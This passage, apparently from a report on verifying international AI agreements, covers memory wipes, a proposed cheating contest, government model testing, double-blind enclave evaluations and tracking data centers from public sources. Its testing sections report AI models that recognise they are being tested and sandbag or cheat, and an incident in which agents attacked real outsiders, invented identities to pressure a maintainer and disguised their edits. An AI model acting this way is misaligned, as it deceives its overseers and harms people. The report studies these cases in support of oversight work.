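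The numbers are linked so that recalculating one takes many steps, each of which is a hash. The method is secure if

*q* < *γ*

where *q* is the number of hashes the host can calculate before time runs out, and *γ* is the smallest number it needs to recover a missing value. Amodo's processor managed 40.9 million hashes a second, so in the one millisecond allowed it could do 40,900. The test set *γ* at 65,536. The condition holds, but on these figures a processor about 1.6 times as fast would break it, so the inspector needs a reliable upper limit on the host's speed. Amodo considers one millisecond a generous allowance, and a shorter limit would widen the margin.

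Speed is the main practical problem. Generating the numbers for 130 gibibytes of memory in one piece would have taken more than 60 hours, because most of the calculated values serve only as intermediate steps. Splitting the memory into chunks made this far quicker. Extrapolating from its measurements, Amodo estimates that one tray of a newer Nvidia system, the GB200, would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks.

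The disks are much slower. Amodo's one-terabyte drive began at its advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes, and averaged only about 160 megabytes a second over the whole drive. Filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours, which is a long interruption for operators who make money by running their machines constantly. Amodo hopes to write to several drives at once or to wipe only part of each system at a time.

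Some memory still survives the wipe. Amodo expects to leave less than one gibibyte for the operating system and drivers, and it has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches. It also had to publish a correction because its first results left out part of the security requirement. Even engineers who were not trying to deceive anyone got a security calculation wrong, which is a good reason to have outsiders check such work before a treaty depends on it.

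### What Amodo's status report found

Amodo has also graded the whole approach, in a report prompted by AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan depends on retrofitting data centers with taps so that each side can check that the other's machines run only inference. Amodo's report describes the state of the engineering this would need. The table below lists some of its grades, as Lucid and *Fides* relay them.

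| Work needed | Grade |
|---|---|
| Methods for recomputation | Active |
| Ways around inexact re-runs | Active |
| AI software whose results are exactly repeatable | Not started |
| Red-teaming of recomputation | Not started |
| Security of the machines that do the re-runs | Not on track |
| Assurance that taps are installed correctly | Not on track |
| Physical security and audits | Not on track |
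| Detection of side channels | Not on track |
| Memory wipes | Uncertain |

*Fides* counts 17 areas of work and lists only four as active, though its breakdown by grade adds up to 18. The active areas shown here are algorithms, which a few researchers can develop on ordinary computers. The lagging areas tend to need buildings, guards, special hardware or experts to act as attackers. *Plan A*, a list of further work for the same scenario, also says that some of the retrofit work is in progress but much more is needed.

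The *Fides* demonstration uses only software. A simulated machine slips one training step into each of a series of inference sessions, and a spot check has about a 46% chance of catching it in any one session and about a 99.8% chance of catching it at least once in ten sessions. In one run, the check caught it in the third session. But the activity is synthetic, and *Fides* warns that its method for telling training from inference would not withstand a determined attacker. It also classes six of the 17 areas as entirely physical, including the installation of taps. A team would need real machines in a real building to test those, which is the main argument for sites like Lucid's.

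Amodo, which produced the grades, has a commercial interest in the field. Its head notes that firms supplying these tools might one day equip every AI data center in the world. Lucid has a similar interest and cites Amodo's grades to justify its own project. These interests are a reason to doubt the companies' optimism about what the technology will achieve, but less of a reason to doubt grades that make it look unready. The field is small. Amodo's head estimates that total spending on technical verification for international agreements has been less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million.

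### A competition in cheating

IFP's proposal is for a contest in which the people checking an agreement are also the people with a reason to break it. A proposed public-private consortium would run it. Teams might come from national AI institutes or AI companies, and the contest would go roughly as follows:

1. Organizers ask AI companies and governments what kinds of agreement they might want.
2. Teams submit designs for verification systems. Judges look for weaknesses on paper and choose the best.
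3. Each chosen team gets full control of a small cluster, drawing less than one megawatt, and a budget for research.
4. The teams run real AI work on their clusters and enter into a series of mock agreements with each other.
5. A team can win a prize by breaking an agreement without the others catching it, or by proving that another team broke one.

One megawatt would power up to about a hundred servers of the kind Lucid is using, not counting the power needed for cooling. The contest could therefore be far larger than Lucid's trial, though still small compared with a leading company's data center. Teams could install any verification equipment they chose on their own clusters, and on a rival's if both teams agreed.

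The mock agreements would vary in difficulty. One might allow inference but no training, and another might forbid the use of a particular model. IFP also suggests a rule that teams may use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) only to make a model safer. It concedes that compliance with this rule may be impossible to verify even in principle, because it depends on the purpose of the training.

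A vendor's demonstration mostly shows that equipment resists the attacks its builder expected. Lucid's arrangement improves on this by having someone else attack the equipment, but the institute still has no agreement to protect and no rival to accuse. The competition would add both. Each team would have to decide how much of its cluster to open to a rival that wants to win, and judges would have to decide what counts as proof. Anyone who found a suspicious reading would face the attribution problem Cankaya raises, because the accused team could blame a bug.

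The contest should also produce better information about the violations inspectors miss. In a real agreement, inspectors have no record of the violations they fail to detect. In the contest, the cheats would presumably have to show the organizers what they did to collect the prize, so the inspectors could go back through their data and see what they overlooked. With several rounds, the inspectors could fix the weakness and find out whether the cheats could cheat in another way.

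The proposal's scoring needs more thought. If teams can win by proving a violation but lose nothing by making a false accusation, they will accuse too freely. The organizers would also learn little about false alarms if every team cheated. They could fix both problems by penalizing wrong accusations and secretly instructing some teams to comply. They would also have to set a minimum size for a violation, or a team could win by hiding a training job too small to concern any government.

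Incentives in a contest also differ from those of a state. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography for when a party that wants to stay hidden will hold back. Cheating does not pay if

*P* × *C* > *G*

where *P* is the probability of getting caught, *C* is the cost of getting caught and *G* is the expected gain. A team that gets caught loses a prize, whereas a government might lose the whole agreement and face retaliation. Teams will therefore gamble on attacks that a government would consider too risky. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but the number of teams that cheat would not predict how often governments would.

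Governments can also use methods that no contest would allow. IFP's examples are blackmailing an employee and secretly building a weakness into the hardware. It wants judges to consider such attacks on paper because the live contest probably would not reveal them. IFP also acknowledges that the teams could not match a leading state's intelligence services, and says their efforts should not replace a test by people who can.

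IFP also suggests simpler prizes, which organizers could launch sooner because they would not have to supply hardware. One would go to whoever can best identify a job from readings such as power and temperature. Early evidence suggests this is easy when nobody disguises the job, so IFP would reward only methods that survive tampering. Another prize would be for faster zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing anything else. These proofs are currently far too slow for large models. An earlier industry competition, ZPrize, paid out more than $4 million and made various zero-knowledge calculations between 2.3 and 11.3 times faster on average, with a gain of 150 times in one category.

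IFP is independent of Lucid and Amodo, but their ideas have influenced it. In its report, IFP says that Lucid and others are developing the competition, and it thanks Amodo's head for comments. Both companies would be natural entrants in the competition or suppliers to it.

### From two servers to a data center

IFP wants the competition to be followed by a pilot data center in which every part is verifiable. Components that withstand attack individually may still work badly together or cost too much. IFP expects to need several pilots before it has a complete design, and it wants intelligence agencies and other top experts to look for ways to evade the verification in each one.

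A pilot would give the first realistic figures on cost. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification equipment only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. A rack of the latest AI servers can cost more than $3 million, according to IFP, so the equipment for each rack would have to cost less than about $300,000, and ideally less than $30,000. The experimental equipment in Lucid's two servers will not show whether that is possible, because prototypes usually cost much more than the same device made in large numbers.

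Security may be a harder obstacle than cost. IFP also proposes a data center built to withstand the most capable spies, and it wants to keep that data center separate from the test site because verification devices may give thieves and disloyal staff new ways in. A company could therefore refuse the equipment because of sincere security concerns, and inspectors would have trouble telling that company from one with something to hide.

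Lucid says that its first configuration is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", and that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips. At eight chips per server, that is 12,500 servers. If each server needs a control module and a network card, inspectors would have to be sure that workers had correctly installed at least 25,000 devices and that nobody had altered them since. Lucid expects the number of devices and the assurance of their installation to be the hardest parts of scaling up. Side channels will also remain, since the project aims to measure and limit them rather than eliminate them.

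Neither company's equipment can reveal anything about undeclared computers where it isn't installed. IFP's competition would reveal nothing about them either if the organizers supplied and knew about every cluster. IFP leaves the search for undeclared sites to intelligence agencies, which could use satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications and records of chip sales.

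## Government testing of AI models before release

Governments have much more practice testing AI models than inspecting the computers that run them. UK AISI and CAISI have both tested leading models before release. These tests resemble inspections in some ways, because the testers examine a secret model while its owner limits what they learn about it. But the owners have mostly been friendly companies that agreed to the tests, and no treaty depended on the results. The tests therefore help governments rehearse the practical side of checking a rival's model, but they don't prepare them to catch a rival that cheats.

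### From the first joint tests to the 2026 agreements

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. They published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The American institute had signed agreements with both companies that August. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the institute has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

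CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified facilities, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets CAISI detect capabilities that a model's refusals could otherwise hide, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST describes the arrangement as a collaboration that leads to voluntary improvements, and mentions no duty to submit a model.

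UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* likewise calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. The British government also has memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with UK AISI. In 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers models at several stages of development, early versions of its safeguards and internal security information. At critical moments the two sides talked daily, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In spring 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and found significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyberattacks.

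Anthropic then declined to let UK AISI test a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release in September. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays this from a *Financial Times* story based on unnamed sources. Anthropic was offering the model only to selected American organizations, but it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let UK AISI test it. A few weeks before the refusal, UK AISI had published an embarrassing report about Mythos 5's behavior during a test. Nobody has shown that the report led to the refusal, but treaty inspectors could not rely on access that a host can withdraw after a bad result.

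Some critics want evaluators to work inside the companies while models are still in development. Jake Taylor, who established the American institute, regrets that its original team had neither the funding nor the access to do so. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he compares current practice to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when it is too late to learn which step went wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. These pledges are also voluntary, and their value for verification will depend on whether the evaluators can watch training runs and whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission.

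### Joint tests by several governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded under another name in November 2024, is a group of government AI institutes. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. They have tested models together to find out whether their methods give consistent results, which would be important if two governments had to accept the same finding.

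UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, published in July 2025, describes the third of these exercises. The exercise covered agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and use tools to carry it out. Nine members took part in at least one of its two strands.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two models on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including English, Hindi, Kiswahili and Mandarin Chinese. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people from the participating countries checked those judgments. In English the agents passed about 40% of the time. The best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other.

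The judges were a large source of uncertainty. One disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and both were too lenient in most languages. In the worst case, where all of the first judge's disagreements were false passes, an agent that should have scored 40% would score 63%. Two governments could therefore run the same test on the same model and reach very different conclusions only because they used different judges.

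In the cybersecurity strand, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on two public sets of hacking problems. The teams all started with ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Each team then changed some settings. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Between 13% and 40% of the failed tasks involved bugs in the test computers, so some scores may have been too low.

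The published summary gives no team-by-team scores, so it doesn't show how closely the three teams matched when they used the same settings. Some difference would be normal. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task and a team gives it *n* attempts, the standard error of the measured success rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model has an even chance of succeeding at a task, its success rate measured over ten attempts has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Two honest teams would typically differ by about 22 points on that task. Most of this random error averages out over a large set of tasks, but a bad judge or a low token limit biases the results on every task in the same direction.

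The finding about token limits may also be out of date. In 2026 UK AISI reported that raising the cap on computing changes both the measured capability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. An agreement that restricted models above a certain capability level would therefore have to specify the test settings, since a host would prefer a low cap that made its model look weak. The American and Soviet governments had a similar problem in 1988, when one instrument measured a lawful explosion as above the treaty limit and another measured it as below.

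The network has made some progress toward common rules. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members agree on, including that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work and state how uncertain their results are. Members had not settled how much to publish when the details of a test could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, a question that would be even harder to settle between rivals.

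No Chinese government body belongs to the network, so any US–China exchange on testing practices would need a separate arrangement. There are smaller points of contact. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations*, from the Singaporean regulator IMDA, lists Concordia AI, a Chinese organization, among the partners. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber tasks. But Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it without asking the developer, and testing it does not raise the problem of getting access to a secret model.

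### A private model and private questions

When an evaluator tests a model over the internet in the usual way, the developer's computers receive the questions. The developer might then train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make future scores less meaningful. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but developers rarely hand over the weights of their best models. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods do particularly little to protect the evaluator's privacy.

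Engineers have tried to solve this problem with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts whatever it holds in memory. The nonprofit OpenMined ran a small pilot in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Neither side risked anything valuable, because the model was GPT-2, which was already public, and the test data was five rows from a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the rest of the time was spent writing the test and getting both sides to approve it.

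In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot double-blind evaluation involving real confidential material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first of its kind for a proprietary frontier-class model. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is small and well behind Google's newest, so the company risked less than it would have with its best. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

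The method that Trask and his colleagues describe goes roughly as follows:

1. One party rents a server with an enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special privileges.
2. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the hash it expects, which anyone can calculate by rebuilding most of the software from public source code.
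3. Each side can provide a mock version of its model or questions, so that the other can write compatible code without seeing the real thing.
4. Both sides approve all the code. They may black out secret passages, but the enclave lets those passages use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data outside.
5. The weights and the questions travel into the enclave through encrypted channels, and the test runs.
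6. The evaluator receives the overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

This is an information barrier much like the one Britain and Norway built for warheads, except that it shows a score instead of a colored light. Both sides still have to trust the barrier itself, as the table shows.

| What needs protection | Main safeguard | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Google approves the evaluator's code before it runs | A flaw in the approved code or in the software around it |
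| Questions and answers | Encryption hides them from the cloud operator | The cloud operator and the chip maker working together |
| Honest running of the test | The signed hash identifies the software | A stolen signing key, or code that loads after the enclave takes the hash |

In the pilot, the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so Google both owned the model and operated the cloud. The evaluators therefore relied heavily on the chip makers not to help Google. Trask and colleagues say the guarantee depends on the user believing that the cloud operator and the chip maker have too little reason to collude. That belief seems reasonable for a commercial test, but it would be much harder to justify for a Chinese inspector whose questions were processed on American chips in an American data center. Cankaya's doubts that two rivals could both trust the same processor apply fully here.

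Software mistakes are another weakness. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a security firm's audit of a different service that uses enclaves. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one case the system loaded a configuration file after taking the hash, so a malicious insider could have added harmful code without changing the hash. The Gemini pilot did not necessarily have the same flaw, but the audit suggests that someone should test the pilot's software by attacking it before a government relies on it. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

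Double-blind testing also makes failures harder to explain, because an evaluator who receives only overall scores cannot read the model's answers. The international network recommends reading transcripts as a basic check on quality, and participants in the joint exercise found software bugs in many of the failures. A double-blind test could allow an agreed examiner to read a few answers, though this would make the test slightly less blind.

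### What friendly tests leave out

Governments and companies have practised setting terms of access, using shared methods and handling secrets, but only with developers that were willing to help. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, of which the best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible, according to the paper. A rival state would have more reason and more means to deceive than most companies.

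A test also does not prove that the developer will deploy the model it submitted. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published only the best score. A state could do the opposite and submit its weakest version. Inspectors would need attestation from the computers that serve the public, and would have to repeat it because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

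Test results could be misleading even if the tested and deployed models match perfectly, because a model that can recognize a test might hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. A host could deliberately train a model to do this. Attestation would not detect it, since the tested and deployed weights would be identical. Keeping the questions secret from the host would not help either, because the model still receives them.

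Models already have some of the skill needed for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on an agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating the agent and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. In July the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating differs from sandbagging because a model that cheats is usually trying to score higher, but it also makes scores harder to interpret. The institute has tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, which is closer to what a treaty trial would need than a normal test before release.

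### When a test causes harm

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a government cyber evaluation from the summer of 2026, in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet.

The most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

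Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

None of the agents broke out of the sandbox. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do at their best. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

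Staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert on July 28, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25. General security monitoring exposed them, rather than anything designed to watch the test. Companies have had similar problems. Taylor notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their systems had hacked outsiders during testing. Hugging Face contained one such intrusion five days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own evaluation.

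A delay like that would be dangerous in a trial between rival governments. If American evaluators were testing a Chinese model with its safeguards off and it attacked a company in a third country, the victim would see an attack from an American government network, and Beijing and Washington could each suspect the other of arranging it. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on who may stop a run, who tells the victims and who gets the logs.

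UK AISI has since decided that its evaluators must justify any internet access, and it is adding live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. It also wants evaluators to limit in advance what a model could do if it oversteps. Live monitoring is awkward to combine with a double-blind test because somebody has to watch what the agent does. An enclave that sends out only scores would keep the agent off the internet, but evaluators could not then learn how it behaves online.

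Evaluators can also replace the real internet with a simulation. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to Ticong. Anthropic cautions that these rates do not predict real-world behavior. A simulation protects outsiders, but if the model notices that its targets are fake, the test may show only how it behaves when it thinks nobody can get hurt.

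## Tracking AI data centers and chips from public sources

Anyone can buy a satellite photograph of a data center, whereas a government that wants to test a secret model needs the developer to hand it over. Researchers outside government now combine such images with permits and company statements to estimate how much computing each large site can do. Their work is a public trial of national technical means, because it tests whether outsiders can find a big cluster and judge its size without entering it. They have become fairly good at measuring sites that nobody is hiding, but they have had little practice at finding sites whose owners want to keep them secret.

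The research institute Epoch AI runs a public database that covered 96 AI data centers in late 2026. Together the sites had 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity available to computing hardware, excluding cooling.

### Measuring Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, houses chips owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked it the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts. By November, an Amazon site in Indiana had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

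**Finding the site.** Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Colossus 2 was easy to find because Musk talked about it publicly. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Colossus 2*, dates the start of land clearing to February 2025.

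**Counting the cooling equipment.** Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power they can draw. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and fans, then calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. In September 2025 Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 megawatts. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, had counted 119 in late August and estimated the same capacity in *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*.

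**Checking the power supply.** The company installed gas turbines at a former power plant just across the state line in Mississippi. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, says power lines carry their output to the data center. The turbines were in place but not fully connected in September. They looked connected by October 19, which helped Epoch AI date the start of the first cluster.

Permits often help here, because American data centers usually need air-quality permits for generators and turbines, and the applications may list each machine's capacity. But what an owner builds may differ from what the permit allows. At the first Colossus site, also in Memphis, the permits covered 15 temporary turbines, while photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.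 The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. In this case outsiders detected that an owner had exceeded a declared limit, but they relied on a flight over the site, which a rival state would not allow.

The most precise evidence came from the owner, SpaceX, whose filing for its stock market listing describes three batches of chips, at least 440,000 in total. Epoch AI estimates the power of their servers at about 830 megawatts and multiplies by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, which gives 946 megawatts.

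### From power to chips

Working in the other direction, an analyst who knows only a site's power can estimate the number of chips:

chips = IT power / (server power per chip × 1.14)

For Colossus 2, the filing implies about 1.89 kilowatts of server power per chip, including the chip's share of the power for memory, networking and ordinary processors. The table applies this figure to the three estimates of the site's power in June 2026.

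| Evidence | IT power | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | about 850 MW | about 395,000 |
| Power supply | about 900 MW | about 418,000 |
| Company filing | 946 MW | about 440,000 |

The bottom row is circular because its power figure comes from the chips the company reported. The other two rows are a better check and fall only 5% to 10% short, but they still use the filing's figure for power per chip. Without the filing, an analyst would have to guess the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases.

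Epoch AI then converts the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same combined peak speed on 8-bit calculations. It rates each chip at Colossus 2 at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, compared with 1.979 × 10¹⁵ for an H100. The site is therefore equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s.

Epoch AI says that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a 946-megawatt estimate, that is a range of 676 to 1,324 megawatts, or about 314,000 to 616,000 chips of this type. The estimate for Colossus 2 is probably more accurate than that because of the filing. For a site without a filing, the range is wide enough to hide a very large training cluster.

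Images can still reveal a large exaggeration. When Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI could see only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. But a country that had agreed to limit its computing would want to understate its capacity, and could hide chillers or spread them among other buildings.

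### Errors and gaps

The evidence for Epoch AI's accuracy is encouraging but limited. It has learned the actual cooling capacity of two sites, and its estimates for both were almost exact. In other cases, its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the reference data, so these comparisons are not an independent test.

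Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Estimating a site's computing from its power also requires knowing the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia where analysts used color streaks around moving fans, water vapor and parked cars to judge which buildings were running. They put the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who mistook Huawei's chips for Nvidia's latest would overestimate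 the site's computing by a factor of about 2.5, even if the power figure were exact.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Epoch says it may also miss obscure sites, and that sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant total. Permits are harder to find in some countries than others, and even a well-documented site may have secret tenants.

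The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for following construction than for discovering sites. Its study compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcements. In an April 2025 press release, the builder said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. The researcher knew where to look because the project was well documented.

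*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public data to record more than 20 facts about each of 775 data center projects outside the United States, including the year of the announcement, the investment and the operator's nationality. American companies operate 48% of these projects when weighted by investment, which the researchers use as a rough proxy for computing capacity. They call the figure an initial estimate.

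This suggests that the US government could seek records on about half of this foreign capacity from companies under its jurisdiction, without using satellites. The review was not designed to find hidden sites, and a dataset built from public information will miss undisclosed projects.

### Following the chips

Other researchers start with the chips and try to trace them to their owners. Companies often do not disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI works from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Small differences in assumptions can change its totals considerably. If a company earned $30 billion from a chip priced between $30,000 and $40,000, it sold between 750,000 and 1 million chips. That difference of 250,000 is more than half the number of chips at Colossus 2.

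*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be only 3% of that remainder.

Customs records may show where a shipment first went, but a dealer can resell the chips in another country, and smugglers falsify or avoid the paperwork. Researchers can estimate smuggling by subtracting the number of chips they can locate from the number they think exist, but any error in either number affects the result. An error of 5% in the world total would be about a million chips, nearly as many as Epoch AI attributed to China.

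Estimates of a country's computing power also differ because researchers may count different things. If a Chinese company rents chips that an American company owns in Malaysia, those chips count toward Malaysia's total by location, America's by ownership and China's by use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that unless the US government requires suppliers to identify their customers, it cannot know how China uses computing.

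In November 2026 the US government moved in that direction. Under a new Commerce Department rule, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. In H100s, the limit is

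12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

The rule shows how little of this activity a government can see from outside. The 758 chips would draw about a megawatt and might sit in a huge data center that also serves many lawful customers, where a satellite cannot distinguish one customer's work from another's.

The rule therefore relies on records. If a data center withholds information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Commerce had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their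 chip imports and power use. Such records could fill some of the gaps in public tracking if companies report honestly.

### A test against a sealed list

Public tracking is not yet a verification trial, because nobody appears to have scored the trackers against a sealed list of true sites. Epoch AI's 45% coverage is not a detection rate. It deliberately leaves out some sites, and it calculates the world total from its own estimate of chip sales. A proper test could work as follows:

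1. An independent custodian chooses a region and collects the location and power of every AI data center there above one megawatt. Utilities, operators and chip sellers supply the information in confidence. The custodian publishes a hash of the list, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
2. The organizers arrange for about 30 of the sites to be hard to find. They ask the owners of large unannounced sites to stay silent, and place small clusters in factories, disused mines and ordinary offices.
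3. They add decoys, such as cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and a hall full of electric heaters with rented chillers outside.
4. Tracking teams have 90 days to search. Some may use only images, while others also get permits, customs records or chip-sales data.
5. Each team submits its suspected sites, with a probability and a power range for each.
6. The custodian opens the list and scores misses, false alarms and errors in size, separately for each type of site.

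Finding all 30 hidden sites would still leave some doubt, because a team that misses 10% of such sites would have about a 4% chance of finding all 30. The power ranges are easier to judge. If a team claims that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true power, then about 24 of the 30 estimates should fall in that range.

Decoys matter because real data centers are rare among large buildings. Suppose a region has 10,000 large buildings and 20 of them contain hidden AI clusters. A method that detects 90% of the clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would find 18 clusters and raise about 100 false alarms. Inspectors could not search all those buildings at short notice, so they would need other evidence to narrow the list.

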